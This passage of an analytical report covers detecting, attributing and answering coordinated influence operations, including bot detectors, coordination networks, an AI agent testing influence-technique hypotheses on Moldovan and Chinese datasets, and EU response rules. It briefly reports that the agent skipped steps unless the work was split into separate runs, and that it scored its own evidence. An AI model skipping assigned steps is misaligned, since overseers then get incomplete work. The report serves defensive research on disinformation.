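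Human reports can also supply some of those labels. In a further experiment, the researchers retrained each detector daily on its original data plus accounts from previous days, then tested it on the current day's accounts.

Detectors that learned from their own confident predictions gained little. In the main comparison, their F1 rose by at most 2.9% and fell by as much as 6.8%, probably because they were reinforcing their own errors. Human reports helped more, improving Llama's F1 by 20% by the fourth day after lowering it on the second and third. These are relative changes, so a 20% gain on an F1 of 0.48 would raise it only to about 0.58.

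La Gatta and colleagues compare this with a "ground-truth" condition, which improved Llama by only 8.5% on the fourth day. They conclude that human reports can replace true labels. But the ground-truth condition used only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly, so the detector learned little about its mistakes. True labels for all the accounts would have been a stronger comparison. The human reports also depended on the true labels, because the researchers again weighted them by each reporter's final F1.

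Training a detector on human reports still makes sense, because a person can report a bot that the detector missed, and the detector's own predictions cannot correct that error. But attackers can file reports too. If an operation's accounts all reported the same journalist, a detector trained on raw reports could start flagging people who post like her. A platform would need to audit its reporters before training the detector on their reports.

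### What happens when bots are rare

Just under half of the accounts used to score hybrid late fusion were bots, compared with 1.9% in the Moldovan Telegram data from Tseng and colleagues. The table applies hybrid late fusion's error rates to the Telegram population, but only as an illustration, because La Gatta and colleagues tested their system on a different platform and on different bots.

| | Experiment | Telegram illustration |
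|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 584 |
| Genuine accounts | 86 | 29,713 |
| Bots flagged (67.5%) | 54 | 394 |
| Genuine accounts flagged (9.3%) | 8 | 2,764 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 12% |

About one flag in eight would be correct. At five minutes per account, an analyst would need around 263 hours to check all 3,158 flags, or about 53 days at five hours a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag at most about 1.3% of genuine accounts.

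The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on only eight mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of false flags is about 5% to 17%, which would mean that between one in five and one in 14 flags is correct.

When bots are rare, the three genuine accounts that human reports kept from being flagged look more important. At their own error rate, the detectors would falsely flag about 3,800 accounts on Telegram, roughly 1,000 more than with human help. F1 barely changed, so it does not reflect this difference. But participants on DartPost reported a quarter of all the accounts, and users of a large platform would report a far smaller share, so they could not clear nearly as many.

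A second test would help more. Suppose it had the same error rates but its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. If the team kept only accounts that both tests flagged, it would have 266 bots and 257 genuine accounts, so about half of the flags would be right, but it would miss 318 of the 584 bots. These figures depend on the mistakes being unrelated, which is more likely if the second test uses a different kind of evidence.

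### Finding groups of accounts that look harmless singly

One such kind of evidence is similarity between accounts. An account that shares four obscure articles about a water company looks like an interested resident, but forty accounts that share the same four articles deserve a closer look.

To find such groups, researchers build a coordination network. They first connect each account to its actions, such as sharing a particular link or using a particular hashtag. They then turn this into a network that connects accounts to each other based on how similarly they behaved, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes.

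In an invented example, account A posts links 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B posts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C posts 4, 6, 7 and 8. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of links two accounts both posted by the number of different links they posted between them. The network would have a strong connection between A and B, which score 3/5, or 0.60, a weak one between A and C, which score 1/7, or 0.14, and none between B and C, which score 0.

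*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several other measures. One, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare items, so two accounts that both link to a little-known website score higher than two that both link to the front page of a national newspaper. Clustering software then looks for groups of accounts with unusually strong connections to each other.

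The network usually contains many accidental connections, and the traditional way to remove them is to delete weak connections. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, kept the most central accounts instead. An account with one strong connection may have a friend with the same interests, but similarities to many other well-connected accounts are harder to explain as coincidence. On past influence operations on Twitter, this method raised precision by an average of 0.42, with similar recall.

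A network built from one kind of behaviour misses groups that coordinate in another way. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified a group of accounts on X before the 2024 US election mainly through the links they shared, but warns that its method would overlook accounts that spread the same message without a link. Luceri and colleagues therefore merged several behaviours into one network. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) did the same for English and Spanish tweets, but had no labelled accounts to check its results against. Some newer systems also use a language model to analyse the text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of FraudSquad, which can pick out reviewers who both post at the same times and write in similar ways.

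Coordination networks can also find accounts run by people, which a bot detector should label as human and not flag. Before Moldova's 2025 election, a Russia-linked network recruited and trained activists to post political messages. According to DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025), the activists watched video tutorials during the day and joined an audio call at 8 p.m., and their supervisors used Telegram bots to assign tasks and collect links to the finished posts.

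### When similar behaviour is innocent

Real people also behave alike without any plan, so similarity alone cannot establish deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtags as examples of unplanned similarity. It uses "coordinated behaviour" for suspicious similarity and reserves "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for cases of established deception.

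Part of their work uses tweets from the 2019 UK general election, where earlier researchers had labelled accounts coordinated if their similarity scores were in the top 1%. This kind of cut-off will always label some accounts coordinated, even when nobody is running an operation. An analyst who receives a list of these accounts therefore needs to know how similar they were in absolute terms, and how similar ordinary accounts are when they discuss the same subject.

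A stricter rule can have the same problem. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) searched posts that X classes as Japanese for Chinese-language accounts that copied and pasted text. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

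They found 734,173 such accounts between May 2024 and March 2026. X later suspended 96.8% of them, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. So crude copying was still very common in 2026, and a simple rule could find it once software had stripped out emoji, links and similar decoration. The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of those matched exactly before this cleaning.

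Most of this activity was not political, however, so an influence analyst would have to search through a lot of spam. In a one-month comparison, the same rule labelled 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts as coordinated. Some of those may also have been spammers, but a list of one in ten accounts is much too long for people to review.

Suspensions are an imperfect way to check any of these methods. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, and by late October 2024 it had suspended only 25% of the accounts in the US election study. The researchers may have flagged genuine users, or X may not yet have acted on the rest.

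When analysts have little time and several suspicious groups to investigate, they can start with the groups that reach people outside their own network. Ichikawa and colleagues found that most reactions in the large cascades they could observe came from the coordinated accounts themselves. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how tweets spread during the UK election. But in their models of known state-backed campaigns, the accounts in some operations were at least as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts in the network.

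### What AI paraphrase does to coordination detection

Copied and pasted messages are easy to find because the text matches, but a language model can write a fresh version of the same message for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this matters by inserting fictional campaigns, written by a language model, into real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Iran and Israel. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, which posted mostly ordinary material and pushed the campaign's message either one or four times a day.

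The table shows how well five detectors distinguished campaign channels from genuine ones, measured by AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Signal | AUC when the campaign is easy to find | AUC when the campaign is harder to find |
|---|---|---|
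| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Shared links | 1.00 (posts carry the same link) | About chance (no link) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims without such names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one post a day, vague claims) |

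The search for identical text failed completely on reworded posts. The detector for similar meaning did far better because it converts each post into a list of numbers that reflects what the post is about, regardless of wording or language. It found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

The detector was less useful against quiet campaigns, in which channels posted the message once a day in their own styles. Its AUC was 0.87, but only about one in 20 channels belonged to the campaign. An analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would usually have found none from the campaign. To catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, the detector would also have had to flag about 32 genuine ones, or 16.6% of them.

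Those mistakes affected some political groups much more than others. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. In a different campaign, set during the war, the detector for similar wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels, the highest share of any group. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or official statements tend to look coordinated, and which side does this most depends on the period and on what the detector measures. A team that uses such a detector should therefore check its error rate separately for each community. The team could also show analysts the common source of similar posts, so they can quickly clear a channel that just republishes agency news.

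The campaigns in this test were simpler than many real ones. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. Real operators may also change their methods when a platform starts removing their accounts. Real campaigns could be harder to find, or easier if the operators are careless.

Searching for AI-written text is a poor alternative. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) reports that coordinated accounts used AI-generated content more than ordinary users did on Telegram, but less than ordinary users did on Facebook. Many honest people also use AI to translate or tidy up what they write. News Arena describes research that looks instead at whether a comment is meant to derail a conversation. *AI is making disinformation harder to spot* (Roberts and Krykoniuk, 2026) gives the example of a commenter who suddenly turns a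 discussion of the cost of living towards a divisive political subject. Rewording the comment would not hide the change of subject. But people with strong opinions often do this too, so a derailed conversation is at most a reason to look at who derailed it.

### Starting from the distorted result

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to find suspect accounts that doesn't depend on what they write. The first step is to look for results that seem distorted, such as a product whose ratings suddenly stop following their usual pattern. The second is to find the accounts that appear repeatedly in those results.

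For each period t, their software compares the spread of ratings with the normal spread for that product. Small samples always differ a little from the norm, so it subtracts the difference that chance would produce. What remains, d(t), is positive when the ratings look odder than expected and negative when they look more normal. Each account u then gets a score:

S(u) = Σ a(u,t) × d(t), summed over all periods t

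Here a(u,t) is the number of ratings the account gave in that period. An account that rated products in three distorted periods, each with a d of 0.3, scores 0.9. An equally active account that rated products in one of those periods and two normal ones, each with a d of −0.05, scores only 0.2, because activity alone does not raise the score.

Guo and colleagues tested this on real Amazon reviews, to which they added invented manipulators. They also created innocent twins that reviewed the same products at the same times in an unmanipulated version of the data. Activity levels could not separate manipulators from twins, but the new score separated them with an AUC of 0.744. In another test, which included different kinds of manipulation, they combined the score with a measure of how often accounts acted together. The better of the two signals had an AUC of 0.750 alone, and the combination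 had an AUC of 0.874, which suggests that each signal detected manipulators that the other missed.

Software can learn the normal pattern of ratings, but political arguments often have no such pattern, particularly in the week of a protest or an attack. The method would therefore be easier to apply to likes or poll votes than to opinions. It also depends on manipulators reusing accounts. An account discarded after one use, as "Sonny Dan" may have been meant to be, would never build up a score. A genuine customer who often reviews products that manipulators target could build up a high score, so an analyst still has to look at the account before anyone acts on it.

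## Investigating a campaign with an AI agent and human analysts

Once defenders have a list of suspect accounts, they still need to learn what the accounts were meant to achieve, whether the same people ran them and who paid. To find out, analysts form a theory about the campaign and test it against the data. Tseng and colleagues built an agent that does much of this testing. They tried it on two campaigns whose fake accounts other investigators had already identified, so they could compare its findings with known answers.

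### How the agent works through a case

A single language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, performs all the tasks that Tseng and colleagues attribute to specialised, collaborating AI components. The software starts the model afresh for each of 15 rounds and gives it the results of every earlier round, which keeps it from drifting from its instructions. Analysts can change the process by editing instructions in ordinary English.

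In the first round, the model only reports how many accounts and posts the data contains, what dates they cover and what details the platform supplies. It doesn't look for anything suspicious yet, because an early theory could bias the later analysis.

Each of the other 14 rounds starts with a technique from DISARM, the catalogue of influence techniques. The model tends to try a new technique after repeated failures and, after a success, to look further into one that has already given a strong result. It also favours techniques that a database query can detect. A secret payment to an influencer, for example, would leave no trace in a table of comments.

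Suppose the model chooses T0049, Flood Information Space. It writes the hypothesis that in some hours, the number of comments should be more than three standard deviations above the hourly average. The standard deviation measures how much the hourly counts usually differ from their average. The model then writes a query that counts comments by hour, runs it and scores the result from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more means strong evidence, and a score below 4 means no evidence.

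The model assigns this score itself, so a high score shows only that it rated its own evidence as convincing. The remaining steps provide a more independent check. The model splits each finding into claims that software can test one at a time. For example, the hypothetical finding "the bots posted short comments at night" contains one claim about length and another about timing. The model then turns each claim into a condition that an account either meets or doesn't, such as "more than half of its comments appeared between midnight and 5 a.m."

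The software then checks the accounts that meet the condition against labels showing which accounts are hostile. A claim passes if it states a clear threshold and has an odds ratio of at least 3 and a p-value below 0.05. The odds ratio is the odds that an account that meets the condition is hostile, divided by the same odds for an account that doesn't. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the condition had nothing to do with hostility. Finally, people who investigate influence operations review the claims that passed.

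Suppose 660 of the 30,297 accounts in the Moldovan Telegram data meet the condition about night-time comments, and 60 of those 660 are bots. That leaves 524 bots among the other 29,637 accounts.

Odds if the account meets the condition: 60 / 600 = 0.100

Odds if it doesn't: 524 / 29,113 = 0.018

Odds ratio: 0.100 / 0.018, or about 5.6

The claim passes easily, although 91% of the accounts that meet the condition are genuine. A pass means that bots meet the condition more often than other accounts do, not that an account that meets it is probably a bot.

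### Two campaigns with known answers

The Chinese data come from accounts that Twitter, now X, linked to state-backed campaigns. Tseng and colleagues merged two collections and kept the Mandarin posts about Guo Wengui, which left 617 operation accounts and 157 ordinary ones. The ordinary accounts used the same hashtags as the operation on the same days, so they don't represent X's users in general.

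The Moldovan data come from OpenMinds, a research company in Kyiv, which studied comments on 88 Telegram channels before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Its software looked for accounts that posted unusually often, at regular times or in repetitive ways, and its analysts checked each suspected account by hand. OpenMinds had found 462 bots by mid-September, according to Kyiv Post, which reprinted the investigation. The count had risen to 584 by election day, when the bots posted 3,797 comments, their highest daily total (Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day*).

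AI wrote the bots' comments. In the first investigation, 95% of them were unique, but people could often still spot them. When one channel reported rain in the town of Comrat, bots posted all 13 comments, and several blamed President Maia Sandu for the weather. A single account left 2,815 comments under one post about Sandu's visit to Italy.

### What the agent found and what it missed

On each dataset, the agent ran 14 investigation rounds and produced three claims per round. Tseng and colleagues counted a technique as passing if at least one of its three claims passed.

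| | Moldova, Telegram | China, X | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that passed | 16 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 24 of 84 |
| Technique tests that passed | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 14 of 28 |

The 60 failed claims weren't necessarily false. Some may have described a real but weak pattern, or lacked a clear threshold. But without the statistical check, an analyst would have had to work out which 24 of the 84 claims to rely on.

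The most useful result came from Moldova, where the agent's patterns led to more than 30 bot-like accounts that the original investigation had missed. That would add about 5% to the 584 already known. Tseng and colleagues don't say how many genuine accounts matched the same patterns, so it's hard to tell how much work it took to find these accounts. The statistical check would have counted them as mistakes, because the existing labels marked them as genuine.

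Other patterns the agent found in Moldova were weaker. Bots tended to write shorter comments, repeat themselves more and attract fewer reactions. Human reviewers found these patterns helpful for borderline accounts but not sufficient to identify a bot, partly because ordinary people also repeat short comments and emoji.

The agent overlooked two signs that OpenMinds had used: how many days in a row an account stayed active, and whether it kept posting the same video link. The second omission was serious because 118 of the first 462 bots were devoted to spreading one AI-generated video attacking Sandu, which they posted in 3,639 comments. A query that counted repeated links could have found the video.

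In the Chinese data, the agent missed synchronised timing, such as two accounts repeatedly sharing the same posts within ten minutes over several days. Human analysts had found this in shares, replies and especially mentions. The agent's final test checks each account against a condition, which probably makes it better at describing single accounts than at detecting coordination between pairs. Other researchers use coordination networks that start from pairs, so a team could run these alongside the agent.

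Some omissions may also be due to the small number of rounds. Fourteen rounds can cover at most 14 of DISARM's 391 techniques, and another run might choose different ones. Repeating the process would take little time or money, since 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of running time and cost $11.40. But the researchers had to split the work into several runs to stop the model from skipping steps, and the $11.40 doesn't cover the work of the people who collected the data, labelled the accounts and reviewed the claims.

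### What a precision of 0.97 means here

The agent's main finding in the Chinese data was a burst of new accounts in August 2018. Of the accounts created that month, 97% belonged to the operation. Human analysts already knew about this burst, so the agent had rediscovered a real pattern.

At a precision of 0.97, 97 of every 100 accounts created in August 2018 would be hostile and three would be ordinary. But flagging every account in this dataset would already give a precision of 0.80, so the creation date adds less than the first figure alone suggests.

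Share of hostile accounts that match: 97 / 617 = 15.7%

Share of ordinary accounts that match: 3 / 157 = 1.9%

A hostile account is therefore about eight times as likely to match as an ordinary one. (This ratio would be the same if 50 or 200 accounts dated from that month.)

If a test had the same match rates in the Moldovan data, it would match about 92 of the 584 bots and 568 of the 29,713 genuine accounts, so only 14% of its matches would be bots. An analyst could still use it to decide which accounts to examine first, but publishing the list of matches would be reckless.

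### The labels that a live investigation lacks

The statistical check requires labels showing which accounts are hostile. Using them is reasonable in an experiment, but investigators of a new campaign are still trying to find out which accounts are hostile. Without labels, the agent can still choose techniques, run queries and score its own findings, but it can't calculate an odds ratio for hostility. Analysts would therefore lose the step that rejected 60 of the agent's 84 claims.

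Labels from an earlier campaign are an imperfect substitute because operators change their methods. Tseng and colleagues report that the operation behind the Moldovan bots moved from highly repetitive comments to more varied, AI-written ones over the previous year. A test that worked on the old comments might fail on the new ones, and analysts wouldn't know until they had checked some accounts by hand.

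Analysts could instead label a small sample of matching accounts for each claim. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of ten accounts for all 42 claims from one dataset, the work would take 35 hours, or seven days at five hours a day. The agent's 35 minutes would then be a tiny part of the investigation. Ten accounts per claim are enough to discard claims whose matches are nearly all genuine, but too few to measure precision exactly.

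The agent also doesn't weight the signs or combine them into a verdict on an account. Tseng and colleagues expect the DISARM codes to make its reasoning easier to audit and to reduce automation bias, but they didn't test whether analysts who saw the codes made better decisions.

### Why people judge intent and name the sponsor

Identifying every Moldovan bot still wouldn't show who was behind them. The bots attacked Sandu and her party, and the local opposition had an obvious motive to pay for such attacks. OpenMinds had to look beyond Moldova to argue that the operation was Russian. It found that 347 of the first 462 bots had also commented in Russian and Ukrainian channels, where they criticised President Volodymyr Zelensky and repeated Russia's negotiating demands. Eight had appeared in channels from occupied parts of Ukraine and overlapped with bot networks that the company had already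 investigated.

A Moldovan party would have little reason to argue about peace terms in Ukrainian channels, so the accounts' activity there is good evidence against a purely local operation. It is weaker evidence about who gave the orders, because a commercial bot farm could work for a Moldovan client and a Russian one at the same time, and its accounts might behave in much the same way.

An agent can count how many accounts appear in both countries' channels. An analyst then has to think of rival explanations and decide what evidence would separate them. In *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, Scala (2026) recommends that analysts consider ordinary debate, genuine activism, reactions to media coverage and amplification by the platform before they conclude that the activity is coordinated manipulation. But waiting for certainty is dangerous, because a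 campaign may have had its effect by the time anyone can prove who sponsored it.

Scala therefore divides attribution into levels. Tactical attribution identifies individual traces, and operational attribution groups them into one operation. Strategic attribution connects the operation to its operators or sponsors, and political or legal attribution assigns responsibility. AI can help most with the first two. The others depend more on evidence from outside the posts, and they can lead to sanctions or a court case, so someone must be able to defend the conclusion.

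Investigators also need to separate the people who start a campaign from those who endorse it. A checklist in EU DisinfoLab's *FIMI monitoring templates* (2026) tells analysts to look for funding or political ties between foreign amplifiers and the people who started the campaign, and warns that "Endorsement is not attribution". If a Russian official shares a Moldovan's complaint about fuel prices, that doesn't make the Moldovan a Russian agent.

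### What evidence an attribution needs

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) combines technical evidence, such as website records and payments; behavioural evidence of how operators spread material; and contextual evidence of what they say, when they say it and who benefits. The report, a joint project of a NATO research centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, applies this framework to real cases.

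After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for replacement websites. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if it shared at least two technical traces with known RT sites, such as an internet address and a Google Analytics code. Sites with the same analytics code send their visitor data to the same account, which is strong evidence that the same people run them.

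The evidence about another site, fondfbr.ru, is less convincing. Its registration listed a "private person", it shared an internet address with about 1,700 other sites, and it used free security certificates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that each feature can be innocent but think the combination raises confidence. The increase is probably small, because many harmless small sites on cheap hosting have all three features. The site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency, a well-known Russian troll operation, is much stronger evidence. An AI agent that gave points for every weak trace could easily mistake a harmless small site for part of a covert operation.

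A false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other shows the value of behavioural evidence. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried it, and their citations led back to the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a propagandist. But the state news agency Tass had published the story before Marochko did, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign of central coordination. An agent could find this mismatch by sorting the publication times, but a person would need to check that the timestamps were correct and that Marochko had not deleted an earlier post.

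Contextual evidence is the easiest to misuse. Ukrainian analysts and the company Osavul used AI software and manual checks to study more than 130,000 messages from the second half of 2023 about corruption in Ukraine. They classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the messages matched Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that elites profit while ordinary soldiers suffer, but a soldier's mother could sincerely say the same thing. The analysts had stronger evidence in one incident, where 11 accounts posted 19 comments that matched templates from the Telegram channel Digital Army of Russia. That shows organised posting, though volunteers can copy templates too.

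Independent investigators cannot get much of the best evidence, and running an agent on public posts for longer won't provide it. Financial records can link an operation directly to the people who control it, but usually only payment companies or the police can see them. Platforms hold private account data and often announce who ran a network without releasing the supporting data. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* found that most public attributions depend on platform data and that most platform takedowns name proxies rather than governments.

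Investigators must also decide whether to publish what they know. A government may stay silent to protect a secret source. Analysts might avoid naming an EU resident who is exercising free speech, but name the same person if they find direct links to a Russian company. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to bring more lawsuits against takedowns and regulators' decisions, which makes a clear record of the evidence more valuable.

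### How much state involvement, and how sure

"Russia did it" could mean that an intelligence officer ran the accounts or that officials were pleased when someone else did. To distinguish such cases, Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-level scale that Healey devised for cyberattacks. Four of its levels are especially relevant to proxies.

| Level | The state's part | Evidence that would support it |
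|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | It encourages third parties but does not control them | Officials repeat the campaign's claims |
| Shaped | It gives third parties some support through informal contacts | The campaign changes its message when the state does, or operators have ties to officials |
| Coordinated | It organises third parties and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
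| Ordered | It directs proxies to act for it | Proof of direct command, with substantial money or technical support |

OpenMinds' published evidence best fits the lower levels because it shows bots repeating Russian positions but includes no contract or order. Smith and colleagues placed the Ukrainian corruption campaign between "shaped" and "coordinated", with high confidence. A range avoids the false precision of a single label when the evidence can't establish the exact relationship.

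Investigators should also say how sure they are of an attribution. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) states attributions with a level of confidence, in the language US intelligence agencies use. Confidence can vary within one network. For example, analysts may be certain that a ministry runs its official account but unsure who runs the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts.

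Teams can use different words for the same level of confidence. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of common scales, a score of 65 out of 100 is "medium" on one scale and "high confidence" on Microsoft's. A journalist who read only the words could think one team was surer than the other when both were equally confident. Teams can avoid this by publishing the number and the scale next to the word.

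Scala also keeps confidence separate from severity, which is the harm a campaign could do if the suspicion is correct. A doubtful report of an attack on an election may need urgent attention, while a confirmed but tiny spam network may need only a note in the files. If analysts merged the two into one "threat score", a severe but poorly supported case could look like a proven one.

### Exchanging findings in a shared format

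Teams that see different parts of a campaign need a common way to record it. Many use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a data format from cybersecurity that represents an incident as linked records. The EEAS encoded every incident in its 2026 report in STIX.

For the Moldovan case, separate STIX records could describe the campaign, the technique T0049 and the accounts. A "uses" link would connect the campaign to the technique, and an "attributed-to" link could connect the campaign to a sponsor. A team could share the "uses" link first and add the "attributed-to" link weeks later, if its analysts agreed on a sponsor. An AI agent could fill in most of the accounts and techniques, while the software allowed only a named analyst to add the "attributed-to" link.

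OASIS Open's *DAD-CDM* project is extending STIX, which was not designed for influence operations, to help organisations share data about them "at machine speed and scale". Smith and colleagues say the extension will include records made specifically for disinformation.

Investigators can also share a group of related findings before they know who is responsible. VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, calls such a group an Information Manipulation Set. EEAS defines it as a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that seem to come from the same actor, who may be unknown. Scala treats each set as a hypothesis that analysts can split, merge or abandon as they learn more. This suits much of what EEAS observes, since 86% of the about 3,000 frequently used channels it mapped were aligned with a state's messages but had no attributed owner.

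Sharing findings between teams has already helped investigations. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI used Anthropic's report to connect it to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The operators had moved from one company's model to another's, so neither company could have seen the whole pattern in its own logs.

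Before the Moldovan election, journalists at the Romanian outlet Context.ro entered hashtags from a DFRLab report into their own software and examined 128 TikTok accounts. The accounts had published more than 6,000 clips in two months, about 2,000 of which contained disinformation or inflammatory material (EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*). The journalists' software, unlike an agent, did not choose its own lines of inquiry. Company reports often leave this distinction unclear. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes OpenAI's investigative work as "AI-powered", which could refer to either kind of tool.

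Sharing can also spread mistakes. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) warns that the rapid growth in monitoring has led to duplicate reports and made operations look larger than they are. Similarly, if three agencies copy one company's attribution into their databases, a fifth team may think it has four independent findings. If each "attributed-to" link records who first made the judgement and on what evidence, the team can see that all four are the same finding.

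## Choosing and delivering an answer

A defending team can often answer a campaign before it knows who ran it, because different answers depend on different facts. To correct a false closing time for polling stations, officials only need to know the real one. A platform that removes an account needs evidence that the account broke its rules, and governments that impose sanctions need evidence of who ran or paid for the operation. A team that waits to establish all of this will usually act too late.

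### The range of answers

The table lists the main answers, roughly from least to most intrusive, with one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Answer | What AI can prepare | What AI can carry out | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | An estimate of the campaign's reach | Monitoring, with an alert if reach grows | Duty analyst, who records the reason |
| Reduced spread | Evidence of coordination | A temporary slowdown within set limits | Platform staff, who set the limits and review cases |
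| Label or added context | A draft note with sources | Submitting the note for review | Human raters or platform staff |
| Correction or advance warning | Drafts and translations | Sending out approved text | The public body responsible for the facts |
| Public exposure | A timeline and an evidence file | Nothing | Head of the defending unit, with legal advice |
| Account removal | Evidence on each account | Matching new accounts to banned networks | Platform staff |
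| Sanctions and disruption of infrastructure | Maps of companies, domains and payments | Checking customers against sanctions lists | Governments, prosecutors and courts |

The order is approximate. Publicly naming a person, for example, can do more lasting harm than removing a throwaway account.

Doing nothing is often the right choice. The EEAS found that most of the persistent operations it tracked in 2025 failed to attract meaningful engagement from real users. The one exception was Storm-1516, a Russian operation that uses AI-generated videos. Publicity can give a failing campaign an audience, and some operators may want that publicity. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that exposing manipulation can spread as much confusion as a successful deception. If a ministry with 200,000 followers rebutted a fake video with 900 views,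 most people who read the rebuttal would be learning of the claim for the first time.

Advance warnings work best against predictable attacks, and Russian operations against elections in 2025 were fairly predictable. According to the EEAS, they began months ahead by discrediting political leaders. During the campaign they exploited domestic disputes, such as immigration in Germany. In the final weeks they attacked the vote itself and encouraged people to stay at home. An election commission could therefore publicise polling hours and warn about false reports of closures before any appear. AI can draft and translate the warning, but the commission should decide what it says, because a careless warning could favour one party or frighten people away from the polls.

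Removals often need repeating. EEAS describes two campaigns in Africa, probably run for Russian clients, whose local operators carried on with fake accounts after Meta's first round of enforcement.

### Moving pressure to suppliers and intermediaries

EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2024) introduced a Response Framework to connect analysis with action. For each incident, defenders decide which responses fit, when to use them, who can carry them out and how. The EU's options fall into four groups: situational awareness, resilience building, disruption and regulation, and external action such as diplomacy. EEAS wants defenders to prepare well before an attack and to apply the lessons of each incident to the next.

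In its 2026 deterrence playbook, EEAS moved the emphasis from single messages to influence operations as an industry, in which states hire contractors who acquire web domains, hosting, SIM cards and fake accounts. Defenders can try to raise the operators' costs at each step. Sanctions can freeze a contractor's assets, police can seize servers if someone has committed an offence, and platforms can cut off advertising income. Public exposure and media education support all of these measures.

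Suppliers are attractive targets because operations share them. EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X that boosted both the China-aligned Spamouflage and the Russia-aligned Operation Overload. Closing that network would have hampered both. In 2025 European police arrested seven people in Operation SIMCARTEL and dismantled a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts. At five minutes per account, analysts would have needed about four million hours to review them all. EEAS doesn't say how many of those accounts were linked to influence operations.

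With this approach, the team uses AI less to sort posts and more to connect domain registrations, company records and payments, many of which the defending unit can get only from police, banks or regulators. People make fewer decisions, but each one needs stronger evidence and is often made by somebody outside the unit. Faster software does little to speed up criminal cases, which only prosecutors and courts can conclude, or EU sanctions, which need the unanimous agreement of the member states in the Council.

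Mistakes can also affect more people. If a host had blocked the internet address of the Prigozhin-linked site fondfbr.ru, about 1,700 other sites would have gone offline.

There is little evidence so far that this kind of deterrence works. The Social Design Agency and Struktura, which run the Russian operation Doppelgänger, are under EU sanctions. In 2025 Doppelgänger used fewer lookalike web domains and seems to have dropped its usual methods on Meta's platforms. But it also began to target Hebrew speakers, and its overall activity held steady or fell only slightly. The EEAS thinks governments could use the existing instruments more consistently.

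### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts for illegal content or a breach of its terms. This covers demotion as well as removal and suspension. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the law or rule in question and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also say whether it used automated tools to find the content or to make the decision. Exceptions include deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

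A platform in the EU therefore can't slow a political network without giving notice. The notice lets genuine users contest a slowdown, but the operators also learn from it that the platform has detected them.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. Lawyers disagree about how closely a person has to look at each complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

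Other articles require platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and require the largest to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

These duties fall on the platform, not on the unit that reports an account to it, but the unit's evidence may appear in the statement of reasons. "This account posted the same false closing time 40 times in an hour" would at least give users something to dispute, whereas users could not tell from "Our detector scored this account 0.93" what they had done wrong.

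### AI-written context notes on X

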